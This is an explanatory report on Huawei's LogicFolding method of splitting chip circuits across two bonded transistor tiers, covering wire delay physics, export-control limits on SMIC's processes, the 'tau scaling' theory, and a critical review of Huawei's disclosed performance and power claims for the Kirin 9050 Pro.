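# Huawei's LogicFolding: how it stacks logic, memory and analog circuits

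## Why do wires limit a chip, and why did Huawei need another way to improve?

LogicFolding is a chip design method in which the Chinese company Huawei divides one circuit between stacked layers of transistors, instead of using the single layer of an ordinary chip. Huawei presented it in May 2026 and shipped it that autumn in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. Much of the delay in a modern chip arises in its wires, so shorter wires can make it faster. Huawei also needed another way to improve its chips because its manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits. This has made the usual method, shrinking the transistors, slow and expensive for Huawei.

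### What a chip consists of

A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current flows between two others. Four transistors make a NAND gate, a basic building block of larger circuits. Engineers design chips using a library of standard cells, which are small prebuilt circuits of the same height but varying width. A library for a leading manufacturing process holds tens of thousands of cells. Software places the chosen cells side by side in long rows, which Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, compare to rows of bricks in a wall.

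A chip's transistors fill only the bottom of it, beneath ten to nineteen layers of metal wiring. The wires in each layer run at right angles to those in the next. The lowest wires are thin and link transistors inside a cell. Those in the middle layers connect cells to one another, and the thick ones at the top distribute power and the clock signal. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis cut through the Kirin 9030 Pro, Huawei's flagship phone chip of 2025, and found fourteen metal layers. The pitch of the wires, which is the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next, is 32.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) at the bottom, 80 to 148 nanometres through most of the middle, and 4,600 nanometres at the very top.

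Designers group cells into larger blocks. The Kirin 9030 Pro is a system-on-chip: one piece of silicon that holds nearly everything a phone needs for computing, including processor cores, a graphics processor, a neural processing unit for AI tasks, and caches. A cache is fast memory that keeps data close to the cores. It is made of SRAM, which usually takes six transistors to store one bit. The chip covers about 140 square millimetres, or roughly 12 millimetres on a side. A wire inside a standard cell is typically shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre, so a wire from one edge of the chip to the other would be more than ten thousand times as long.

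### The clock and the critical path

A clock signal, a voltage that rises and falls at a steady rate, synchronizes all these circuits. On each tick, storage elements called flip-flops each capture one bit and hold it until the next tick. A chain of logic gates between one flip-flop and the next computes a new value, which must reach the second flip-flop and settle before the next tick.

The time between ticks must therefore cover the slowest path between any two flip-flops, called the critical path. If it takes 0.2 nanoseconds, as in an example from Wong and colleagues, the clock cannot run faster than 5 gigahertz, even with no margin for manufacturing variation. The fastest core of the Kirin 9030 Pro runs at 2.75 gigahertz, which allows 0.36 nanoseconds per tick. Only speeding up the critical path allows a faster clock, and only until another path becomes the slowest, so a designer who wants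 a much faster clock has to shorten many paths.

### Why a long wire is slow

The delay along a path is the time its logic gates take to switch plus the time its wires take to carry the result. Wires add delay because a wire has to fill with charge before the voltage at its far end changes. The wire's resistance, R, limits the current flowing into it, and its capacitance, C, is the charge it takes up per volt. Their product is a time, written τ (tau), and the resulting lag is called the RC delay.

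Resistance and capacitance both grow with length, so their product grows with the square of the length. Ho, Mai and Horowitz (2001), in *The Future of Wires*, approximate the delay of a long wire as

delay ≈ (delay of the driving gate) + ½ · r · c · L²

where r and c are the resistance and capacitance per millimetre and L is the length. A wire half as long has a quarter of the RC delay.

Designers already speed up long wires by breaking them up with repeaters, small amplifying circuits that regenerate the signal. Delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square, so shortening a wire that has repeaters brings a smaller gain in speed than the square law suggests. But repeaters take up silicon and use power, and each one needs a connection from the upper wiring down to the transistors and back. When Ho and colleagues spaced repeaters to minimize delay, the repeaters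 added 60% as much capacitance as the wire itself. Using fewer and smaller repeaters cut the total capacitance by 30% but made the signal about 13% slower. Shortening a wire also removes some of its repeaters and saves the energy they use.

Wires mattered less when transistors were slower. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension by 30%, the cross-section of each wire halves, so its resistance per millimetre doubles, while its capacitance per millimetre hardly changes. A short wire inside a block also becomes 30% shorter, which offsets the higher resistance, so its delay stays about the same while the transistors around it get faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip stays the same length, so its delay doubles without repeaters. Ho and colleagues therefore expected long wires to be the main problem, and short ones to keep pace with the transistors or fall behind slowly.

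Copper's resistivity has also risen more than Ho and colleagues expected. An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres between collisions. In a narrower wire, it also hits the sides of the wire and the boundaries between copper grains, which raises resistivity. They allowed for a loss of around 10% from this effect. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?*, the resistance of a line less than 10 nanometres wide is about ten times what ordinary copper would give. Copper also needs a barrier layer to stop it from seeping into the insulator, and in a 10-nanometre line the barrier leaves only 2 to 4 nanometres for the metal.

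Huawei's chips have not reached that extreme. The narrowest wires in the Kirin 9030 Pro are 21.5 to 24 nanometres wide, close to the 25 nanometres at which copper's resistivity rises steeply, according to *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (Islam, 2026). The wires higher up are wider, so the effect is weaker in them. Their problem is mostly length, which a designer can reduce without a new metal or factory.

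Wires cause a large part of the delay on many critical paths, but the share differs from path to path, so no single ratio describes a whole chip. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in alternative metals for advanced interconnects*, a peer-reviewed survey, conclude that RC delay in the wiring governs overall signal delay more than transistor switching speed does. Tingbo He, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, goes further in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), writing that the resistance and capacitance of local wiring now exceed the transistor's own transit time "by several factors". That comparison probably overstates the effect of wiring, because it uses a bare transistor, and a logic gate in a real circuit also has to drive other gates. Ho and colleagues made the same objection to a well-known industry graph of their day, which showed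 a delay of 5 picoseconds for a lone transistor when a realistically loaded gate of that generation took about 90 under worst-case conditions.

### What a node name means

Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation with a node name such as "7 nanometres". The journalist Samuel Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, traces the number to the length of the transistor's gate, which for many years was roughly half the pitch of the metal wires. Each generation cut these dimensions by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor and so doubled the number that fit in a given space. In the mid-1990s the gate length and the half-pitch began to diverge. Transistors at the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, and Intel's 22-nanometre transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates. Most of the important features of a 7-nanometre chip are considerably larger than 7 nanometres.

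A node name is now a brand that each manufacturer chooses for a generation of its technology. A single measurement can be just as misleading. The smallest wire pitch in the Kirin 9030 Pro is below the 36 nanometres of processors made with Intel's much newer 18A process, but 18A can fit far more transistors into the same area. A fair comparison needs at least transistor density, speed and power use.

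### Huawei's loss of the leading processes

Manufacturers print circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. A shorter wavelength allows finer detail. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, supplied by the Dutch company ASML, use 13.5 nanometres. The equipment maker Applied Materials says EUV can print features at a pitch of 25 nanometres in a single exposure. China has no access to EUV machines.

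Huawei designs its own chips but relies on other companies to manufacture them. Until late 2020 it was one of the largest customers of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, and it was among the first to use TSMC's N5 process. US export controls then ended its access to TSMC. For a time Huawei's best phones used 4G-only versions of processors from the American firm Qualcomm. In late 2023 Huawei returned to its own designs with the Kirin 9000s, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC made that chip and its next two successors on its N+2 process, and the Kirin 9030 on N+3. These are the second and third generations of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class technology, and neither uses EUV.

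SMIC gets fine lines from DUV machines by multiplying the lines after printing them. The factory prints a line, coats its two sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two narrower lines at half the spacing. A second round turns the two into four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that N+3 starts from a printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nanometres and ends with transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, about 32 nanometres apart. The lowest wiring layer also seems to need two rounds, and the next two layers one round each. Each added step raises the cost and the risk that one pattern will be slightly misaligned with the last. Tightly spaced layers also need more masks.

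This effort has increased transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, about 5% more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. But N6 is several generations old, and N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A.

Speed and power look worse. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro draws about 4.5 watts. At similar power, the large core in Apple's M1, a chip from 2020, is 57% faster on integer tasks. Apple's current low-power core beats the Kirin core by 20% while drawing only 1 watt, though this comparison is a little harsh because Apple built its core to save power and Huawei runs its core for speed. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of the gap to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind the newest ones, rather than to the manufacturing process. Better transistors would still improve both speed and power,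 because they switch at lower voltage and leave room for larger cores.

The top clock speed of Huawei's phone chips rose by less than 6% in two years, from 2.6 gigahertz in 2023 to 2.65 in 2024 and 2.75 in 2025, according to Tingbo He's figures. (Ahmad and Wagner give 2.5 gigahertz for the 2024 chip, which would make the 2025 increase larger.) Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further SMIC process, which they call N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, though it would be harder to achieve than N+3 was. That would match the density of TSMC's N5, the process used for the chips Huawei was buying in 2020.

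Even the older machines may become harder to get and maintain. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026), the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend the limits to the more advanced DUV systems and to support for equipment already in China, and would give allied countries 150 days to align their rules. It was still a proposal in early December 2026, when the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

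Tingbo He says that after 2020 her team had to find a way to keep improving a single chip while the process stayed fixed. She argues that the rest of the industry will face the same problem. Her view has independent support from Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's international roadmap. He told Moore that lithography would reach its limit around 2029 and that stacking would then be the only way to raise density. Huawei reached its limit earlier because of the export controls.

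Stacking is one of several ways to combine separate pieces of silicon, called dies, in a package. A chiplet is a small die that holds only part of a system, so a manufacturer can make the parts separately, on different processes if that is cheaper, and then connect them. In a 2.5D package, the dies sit side by side on a carrier, often a slice of silicon with fine wiring. In a 3D package, they sit on top of one another, with vertical connections between them. Chiplets can go into either kind of package. In most 3D products, each die holds complete blocks. AMD's V-Cache, for instance, puts a die of cache memory above or below a processor die. LogicFolding is also a form of 3D stacking, but it splits individual blocks between dies, so that logic gates on the same critical path can sit on different dies.

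## What has Huawei disclosed, and when?

Most public information about LogicFolding comes from Huawei. Between May and October 2026, the company gave a keynote speech, posted two papers (one in two versions) and launched the phones that contain the folded chip. Both papers are preprints on ChinaXiv, a server run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and their sole author is Huawei's chip chief, Tingbo He. ChinaXiv lists the first as awaiting peer review.

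### The keynote and the first paper

On 25 May 2026 Tingbo He spoke at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS) in Shanghai. She posted *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* the same day. Huawei (2026) announced that its first folded chips for phones would arrive in the autumn. It also expected its high-end chips of 2031 to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

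She told the conference some things that are not in the paper. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026), she expected processor clock speeds to pass 5 gigahertz by 2031, and many of the techniques for joining the layers to reach wider production only from 2027. She named two large unsolved problems: heat, and design software, which cannot yet handle freely folded logic.

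Huawei's announcement also said that the company had designed and mass-produced 381 chips "based on the τ Scaling Law" in six years. None of them used LogicFolding, since the Kirin of autumn 2026 was to be the first chip of any kind to do so. In the paper, Tingbo He writes a little more cautiously of "lessons" from the 381 chips, which went into phones, AI systems, cars, industrial equipment and infrastructure. She does not list the chips or give their delays. The count therefore shows how much Huawei designs, but it is weak evidence for a law that the company published only after making the chips.

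### Huawei's definition of LogicFolding

Tingbo He defines LogicFolding as a chip design method that divides digital, analog and memory circuits between "vertically stacked active tiers" to improve speed, power and area together. An active tier is a layer of working transistors with its own wiring, and the first folded chip has two.

The tiers connect through hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon by fusing their copper pads without solder. Designers treat the boundary between the tiers as another metal layer, and the two tiers as a single continuous circuit.

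The definition sets no minimum for how much of a chip a designer must fold, so LogicFolding can mean anything from splitting a few paths to dividing a processor cell by cell. In the first product, Huawei folded selected critical paths and left much of the design alone, a choice Tingbo He calls "deliberately conservative".

### What τ scaling is

Tingbo He presents LogicFolding as one application of τ scaling, her proposal to measure progress by falling delay instead of shrinking transistors. She argues that smaller transistors helped users by saving time, because they switched faster and signals had less distance to cover. If so, a company that can no longer shrink its transistors can look for other ways to save time.

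She defines a delay, τ, at each of four levels:

- Transistor: the time one transistor takes to switch, measured in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).
- Circuit: the RC delay of a signal along its path, which LogicFolding is meant to reduce.
- Chip: the time a chip needs to compute a result or fetch data from memory.
- System: the time that messages and synchronization take between chips, up to about a second for a job in a data centre.

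The delay at each level includes the delays below it, plus whatever the level adds through its own organization and communication. She writes the whole as

τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

without specifying the function f. Her rule for progress is

τₙ₊₁ = τₙ / α

where n is the generation and α is the factor by which delay falls. From Huawei's production experience, she puts α at about 1.3 per year for phones and other devices with little power to spare, about 1.5 for safety-critical autonomous systems, and up to 10 for AI workloads. At 1.3 a year, a delay would fall to roughly a quarter of its starting value in five years. At 10 a year, it would fall to a hundred-thousandth.

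### Does the rule predict anything?

As it stands, the rule sets a target but doesn't make a prediction, because some value of α fits any improvement and α differs between applications. To make a prediction, Huawei would have to specify which delay it means, how to measure it, and what α will be in future years.

The clock speed of Huawei's phone chips does not fit an α of 1.3 a year, although it is an obvious test because the critical path limits it. At that rate, the clock should have risen by 69% between 2023 and 2025, but it rose by less than 6%. The same rate would take it from 2.75 gigahertz in 2025 to about 7.9 gigahertz in 2029, whereas Tingbo He's roadmap shows 4 gigahertz. Her α for phones must therefore describe something broader than the clock, perhaps the performance of the whole device. Huawei's figure of 31% for the overall gain of its autumn 2026 phones would match an α of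 1.3, but it covers a single year and comes from a test that the company has not described.

Older scaling laws were more specific than τ scaling. Gordon Moore's 1965 observation concerned the number of transistors in a given area, which can be counted and, in the law's familiar form, doubles about every two years. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues used physics to show that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage in proportion keeps the electric field inside it constant. τ scaling has no comparable derivation. It also places no limit on power, as Tingbo He acknowledges when she calls τ "a time law, not a joule law", so a system that runs ten times faster on ten times the power would satisfy it.

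She sees the main benefit as a common unit. Process engineers, circuit designers and system architects can all express their work in seconds, so they can see whether an improvement at one level still helps at the next. This seems a reasonable way to run a large engineering organization. She also gives a more concrete test for each added layer: the savings from folding must exceed the penalty from the resistance and capacitance of the vertical connections. Engineers can check this for a given circuit, and may find that folding isn't worthwhile.

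G. Dan Hutcheson of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights wrote of the theory that "there's little new here" (Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*). That seems fair for τ scaling, since engineers had been working to cut wire delay for decades, but less fair for LogicFolding, because most stacked products keep each block whole on one die.

### The production data of July

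On 3 July Tingbo He posted a second version of the paper, which compares the folded chip, which she calls Kirin 2026, with the planar Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025. Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, reports that both chips use the same process node and that Huawei ran the new one at 25 degrees Celsius and 0.9 volts. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, the older chip needed 1.1 volts for the same performance, and the new core takes up 62.5% of the old one's area.

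The July version also changed the meaning of a headline figure. In May, Tingbo He claimed a 41% gain in power efficiency. In the English abstract of the July version, Tingbo He claims 41% less power at equal performance. That is a much larger improvement, because 41% more work per watt would cut power by only 29%. The other July figures support the new wording. A core that uses 59% of the power in 62.5% of the area has a 5.6% lower power density, the same drop that Deng reports.

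### An interview and a paper on heat

Huawei's next public statement on its chip strategy came from Liao Heng, its top semiconductor scientist, in a four-hour interview with a Chinese influencer that aired in late July. The interview seems to be the source for Li's *Huawei's 18-tier pagoda challenges Nvidia's chip-scaling playbook* (2026), a DIGITIMES report of 5 August. The Star's *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face* (2026) explains that the pagoda was Liao's metaphor for the whole AI industry, from chipmakers to model developers, so the DIGITIMES headline does not describe a chip with 18 layers. The Star's account contains no new measurements of LogicFolding, but Liao said outsiders could judge the method once firms such as SemiAnalysis and TechInsights had taken the new phone chip apart.

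On 4 September Tingbo He answered the objection about heat in a second paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). She argues that moving data across a chip uses more energy than computing with it, so shorter wires save power. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) summarizes the measurements: at equal performance, power fell by 66% in the neural processing unit, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the fastest processor core.

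The paper also gives the fullest account so far of the connections between the tiers. The Kirin 2026 has about 50 million, with centres 1.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart, and 10 to 15% of them carry signals. Test silicon for the 2027 chip has more than 100 million, with centres 1 micrometre apart.

### The launches of September and October

Huawei launched the chip as the Kirin 9050 Pro at an event in Guangzhou on 7 September, in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) notes that Huawei had not introduced a new Kirin chip at a flagship launch for six years. The Mate 90 series followed on 1 October.

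Reports of the launch disagree about what improved by 42%. *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (Global Times, 2026), relying on the People's Daily, attributes the gain to the chip. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) quotes Huawei's statement that the whole phone improved by 42% over its predecessor through software, hardware, chips and cloud computing together. The second version is more likely to be right, because Huawei gives a gain of 31% for the top Mate 90 models, which use the same chip.

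Huawei's marketing also makes it unclear which chips are folded. Huawei says in its press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Launches the HUAWEI Mate 90 Series* (2026), that every phone in the series has a "Tau chipset". But the standard Mate 90 uses the Kirin 9030, whose Pro version Tingbo He lists as planar, and the Mate 90 Pro uses a Kirin 9035. Huawei applies the name LogicFolding only to the chip in the Pro Max and the models above it. It says that chip has 5 million signal connections and a bandwidth of 125 terabytes per second between its two dies. The number of connections fits the lower end of the range in the September paper.

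### What Huawei measured and what it only expects

The table lists the main claims, the date on which Huawei first made each one in this form, and what lies behind it.

| Claim | First made | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Density rises from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre | 25 May | Calculated from cell dimensions |
| Fastest core runs at 3.1 gigahertz, up from 2.75 | 25 May | Huawei's measurement |
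| Fastest core uses 41% less power at equal performance | 3 July | Huawei's measurement |
| Graphics uses 58% less power, neural processing unit 66% less | 4 September | Huawei's measurement |
| Overall performance rises by 31% | 1 October | Huawei's figure, test not described |
| Clock reaches 4 gigahertz in 2029 | 25 May | Projection for an unbuilt chip |
| Density equals that of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 | 25 May | Target |

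Huawei's measurements come from real chips, but the company chose the conditions and the comparison. Tingbo He includes the density figure among results "measured on Kirin 2026", although she calculates it from the dimensions of a standard cell.

Her roadmap marks both the Kirin 2026 and the Kirin 2027, at 3.39 gigahertz, as "Silicon", so Huawei already has the 2027 chip in the laboratory but has not yet sold it. The roadmap marks the chips for 2028 and 2029, at 3.71 and 4 gigahertz, as "Pre-silicon". TechSoda reports that Huawei has finished their basic architecture and is checking the designs before sending them to the factory. These clock speeds are projections from actual designs, which makes them more credible than targets with no design behind them, though manufacturing could still change them.

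Huawei's targets for later years have less support. The 1.4-nanometre figure for 2031 refers only to density and does not mean that Huawei expects to print finer features. The first paper also gives two dates for reaching 400 million transistors per square millimetre, 2031 in its closing pages and 2035 in the section on LogicFolding. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports the 2035 date from the July version. Huawei also aims to bring the connections between tiers to within 720 nanometres of one another over the next three years.

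Huawei has not disclosed who makes the chip. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) reports that observers widely believe SMIC makes it, and that SMIC did not respond to a request for comment. The July paper supports this view, because the new chip uses the same node as the Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC made. Tingbo He thanks her foundry and equipment partners without naming them. Her keywords for the July version include wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding, in which a factory joins whole wafers before cutting them into chips, but she does not say which company does the bonding.

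Yield and cost are also unclear. Tingbo He gives a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy", meaning that spare connections replace faulty ones. The context suggests that this is the yield for joining the tiers, and she gives no figure for finished chips. On cost, she says only that the roadmap is economically viable. *Huawei's 'Tau Scaling Law' promises high-end chip performance on mature nodes* (Gong, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said on 31 May that companies could use the method to make chips more cheaply with 7-nanometre technology. He was comparing it with the newest processes, which Huawei cannot use. According to AsiaOne, folding needs more wafers than making a planar chip on the same process. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told reporters before the October launch that capacity for phone chips was still tight, partly because Huawei's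 AI chips are made on the same production lines. But he said that Huawei would use more folded chips in future phones.

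## How does folding a circuit shorten its wires and make it faster?

A second tier shortens wires by letting more connected logic gates sit close together. Ideally, all the gates on a critical path would sit side by side. But most of them also connect to gates on other paths that need the same space, so some end up far from the gates they drive. Adding a tier directly above roughly doubles the number of cells that fit within a given distance of any gate.

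Suppose a path runs from one flip-flop through a dozen gates to another flip-flop. On a planar chip, most of the wires between these gates are short, but one might run 300 micrometres across a block. To fold the path, the designer moves the gates after that wire to the other tier and places them as nearly as possible above the gate that drives them. The signal then travels only a few micrometres vertically, through the metal layers of its own tier, a bonded copper pad and the metal layers of the other tier. The moved gates have other connections too, so some sideways distance usually remains, which an ordinary wire covers.

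A shorter wire has less resistance and capacitance, so the signal arrives sooner, and the designer may be able to remove some repeaters. Folding doesn't make the transistors switch faster, so it reduces only the delay that comes from wires.

### How much shorter the wires become

Dividing a square block's cells evenly between two tiers gives each tier half the block's area. If the block's sides have length s, each tier has an area of s²/2 and sides of length s/√2, or about 0.71s. If the cells keep their relative positions, every sideways distance in the block shrinks by 29%.

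The RC delay of a wire without repeaters grows with the square of its length, so when folding shortens the wire to 1/√2 of its original length, the delay halves. The delay of a wire with repeaters grows in proportion to its length, so the same shortening reduces it by 29%.

With n tiers, each tier has sides of length s/√n. The delay of a plain wire then falls to 1/n of its original value, and the delay of a wire with repeaters falls to 1/√n.

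| Tiers | Wire length | Delay of a plain wire | Delay of a wire with repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 58% | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Each further tier helps less. The second removes 29% of the original wire length, the third another 13% and the fourth 8%.

Rearranging a square block's cells into two smaller stacked squares shortens the wires more than folding the layout down the middle like a sheet of paper, which leaves the block half as wide but just as tall. Wires on a chip run at right angles, so the distance between two cells is the horizontal distance plus the vertical one. For two randomly chosen points, the average distance falls by 29% with the two smaller squares and by 25% with the fold.

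This idealized calculation ignores the vertical connections and assumes that distances between cells shrink along with the block. Wires inside a standard cell stay the same length because the whole cell stays on one tier, and wires between adjacent cells are already too short to shrink much. But a designer can shorten a particular wire by far more than 29% by placing the gates at its two ends one above the other.

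### An example with numbers

If folding shortens the same 300-micrometre wire, still without repeaters, by the average 29%, its length falls to 212 micrometres. The numbers below are illustrative round numbers, not Huawei's. The example assumes that each micrometre of wire has a resistance of 10 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads, and that the driving gate behaves like a resistance of 1,000 ohms.

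| | Planar | Folded, before adding the vertical link |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 micrometres | 212 micrometres |
| Resistance of the wire | 3,000 ohms | 2,120 ohms |
| Capacitance of the wire | 60 femtofarads | 42 femtofarads |
| Delay from the gate charging the wire | 60 picoseconds | 42 picoseconds |
| RC delay of the wire itself | 90 picoseconds | 45 picoseconds |
| Total | 150 picoseconds | 87 picoseconds |

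The wire's own part of the delay halves, but the gate's part falls by only 29% because it depends on the wire's capacitance and not on its resistance.

The vertical link cancels some of this gain. Suppose it adds 100 ohms and 5 femtofarads halfway along the wire. The gate and the first half of the wire must also charge the link, which takes about 10 picoseconds. The link's resistance also slows the charging of the second half, adding about 2 picoseconds. The total delay is about 100 picoseconds, a third less than on the planar chip.

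The older Kirin's fastest core runs at 2.75 gigahertz, so each clock cycle lasts 364 picoseconds. Cutting 50 picoseconds from the critical path would allow a clock of about 3.2 gigahertz, if no other path was slower. In practice, a designer would probably already have put repeaters on a wire this slow, so folding would save less.

### When folding makes a path slower

Tingbo He writes her test for each added layer as an inequality:

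τ_benefit > τ_penalty

The penalty is the delay from the resistance and capacitance of the vertical connections. She describes the benefit as energy savings plus the reduction in wire length. Energy and time have different units, so they cannot simply be added. Folding makes the circuit faster only if shortening the wires saves more delay than the vertical connections add.

Folding slows down short wires because the vertical link adds more delay than the shortening removes. With the same assumptions as before, a planar wire of 50 micrometres has a delay of 12.5 picoseconds. Folding cuts that to about 8, but the link adds more than 6. Between the long wire and this short one, the delay added by the link falls by only about half, from 12 picoseconds to 6, while the saving falls from about 63 to about 4. A link with less capacitance would make folding worthwhile for shorter wires, which is one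 reason Huawei wants smaller and more closely spaced bonding pads.

Folding can also fail to speed up a path that changes tiers too often. Each crossing adds delay, so splitting a chain of gates at every second gate could add more delay than the shorter wires remove. And if a path consists mostly of slow gates joined by short wires, folding can remove little of its delay.

A through-silicon via, a conductor that runs through the silicon, can add delay beyond its own. It has a keep-out zone around it where no standard cell can go, so cells that would have been there have to move, and their wires may become longer. A designer therefore has to compare the timing of the whole block before and after folding, not just that of one wire.

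Tingbo He says folding already passes the test for critical paths in phone chips and for memory. She says the boundary differs between workloads, and she expects it to move as the bonding pads get closer together.

### How much wire Huawei removed

In May she reported that folding had shortened the wires of "a representative processing core" by about 30%. According to Silicon Semiconductor's account of her keynote, the 30% refers to the clock tree, the network of wires that carries the clock signal to the flip-flops. The figure is therefore probably too narrow to confirm the 29% rule.

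The September figures fit that reading, with a reduction of about 20% in typical cores and up to 70% on some critical paths, as TrendForce reports. They also include a 28% reduction for the clock wiring of one processing module, according to *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. So 20% is the better estimate for a whole core, and the figure of about 30% applies to its clock network.

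The 20% reduction is also consistent with this chip's geometry. The fastest core of the Kirin 2026 takes up 62.5% of its predecessor's area, compared with 50% for an ideal fold. The square root of 0.625 is 0.79, so the wires should be about 21% shorter. The two figures may not cover exactly the same circuits, since the 20% is for typical cores and the 21% is for the fastest core. But their agreement makes the 20% credible and suggests that the wires became shorter mainly because the core became smaller.

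The 70% figure is harder to interpret. TrendForce applies it to whole critical paths, but 李 (2026), in *华为何庭波，再次更新韬定律论文*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, applies it only to some of the wires on those paths. The speed gain depends on which reading is correct. If wires with repeaters caused half of a path's delay and all of them were shortened by 70%, the path would take 35% less time and could run at a 54% faster clock. If only one wire were shortened that much, the gain could be small.

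财联社 also reports that signals which used to cross hundreds of micrometres now travel about a tenth as far. This can be true of a few long wires, where one end now sits almost directly above the other, but not of the wiring in general, because the average wire length fell by only 20%. Most connections probably stay within one tier, since the chip has billions of transistors but only 5 to 7.5 million vertical connections that carry signals.

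### Why the clock network gained more

The clock signal has to reach every flip-flop in a block at nearly the same moment. A single wire could not drive so many, so designers build a tree of wires. The signal enters at the trunk and splits repeatedly, and buffers, which are small amplifiers like repeaters, strengthen it at many points. If one branch is faster than the others, the designer may add buffers to slow it down so that all the branches have similar delays.

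The remaining difference in arrival time between two flip-flops is the clock skew. It matters because it can take time away from the logic. If the second flip-flop on a path receives its tick 20 picoseconds before the first one does, the signal has 20 picoseconds less to get there. The time between ticks must satisfy

T ≥ t_flip-flop + t_gates + t_wires + t_skew

where t_flip-flop covers the time the first flip-flop needs to release its value and the second needs to capture it. Folding reduces t_wires directly. It also reduces t_skew, because a smaller block needs a smaller clock tree, with less distance over which its branches can drift apart.

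Huawei reports larger improvements in the clock tree than in ordinary wiring. In the one module 财联社 gives figures for, the number of clock buffers fell 56%, from 43,600 to 19,000. Tingbo He's May paper reports more than 50% fewer clock buffers and 25% less skew for a representative core.

Shorter wires explain only part of the fall in buffers. At the same length of wire per buffer, a 28% reduction in wiring would have left about 31,400 buffers. Huawei removed another 12,400, so each remaining buffer serves about 65% more wire than before. This is probably because a smaller tree needs fewer levels of branching and fewer buffers to equalize its branches. Huawei may also have used larger buffers or improved the tree in ways unrelated to folding, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

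Having fewer buffers probably matters more for power than for speed. The clock tree switches on every tick, even when the logic is doing no useful work, so each buffer removed saves energy continually. Reducing skew has a modest effect on speed. If the older core had 20 picoseconds of skew, a 25% reduction would save 5 picoseconds of a 364-picosecond clock cycle, allowing a clock about 1.4% faster.

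### The rise from 2.75 to 3.1 gigahertz

The Kirin 2026's fastest core runs at 3.1 gigahertz, nearly 13% above the Kirin 9030 Pro's 2.75 gigahertz. Tingbo He writes that the clock "returns to" 3.1 gigahertz, so Huawei had reached that speed before.

The July version of her paper adds the conditions of the test: room temperature and a supply of 1.1 volts, according to the Chinese translation by ZeR0 (2026), in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*. The planar core also ran at 1.1 volts in Huawei's comparison of power use. This is important because a higher voltage makes transistors switch faster, and Huawei could otherwise have reached 3.1 gigahertz simply by raising it. (Huawei can also use the time saved to lower the voltage at the old speed, which is how it gets its power savings.)

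The effect of shorter wires is easier to see in the processor core than in the graphics or AI circuits. Graphics and AI circuits can spread their work over additional units that each run more slowly, so a lower clock doesn't necessarily make them slower overall. A processor core often has to finish one instruction before it can start the next. Tian Feng, a technology analyst whom Shanghai Securities News interviewed for *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读*, says that the core therefore benefits from folding only through the shorter wires.

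A rise from 2.75 to 3.1 gigahertz shortens each clock cycle by 11%, from 364 to 323 picoseconds. Shorter wires could achieve this only if wires caused enough of the critical path's delay. If all of the path's wires had repeaters and became 20% shorter, they would need to have caused about 56% of the delay. That share drops to about 39% if the wires became 29% shorter, and to 16% if they became 70% shorter. All three shares are possible for a path with long wires, so the claimed speed is plausible. But Huawei has not published the delay of any single path before and after folding, which would be the most direct evidence.

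Some of the gain may not come from folding. Tingbo He lists a separate improvement of over 5% in the chip's performance from adjusting the clock skew after manufacture. She doesn't describe the method in the May paper, but such schemes generally use clock buffers with an adjustable delay, which the manufacturer sets after testing the finished chip.

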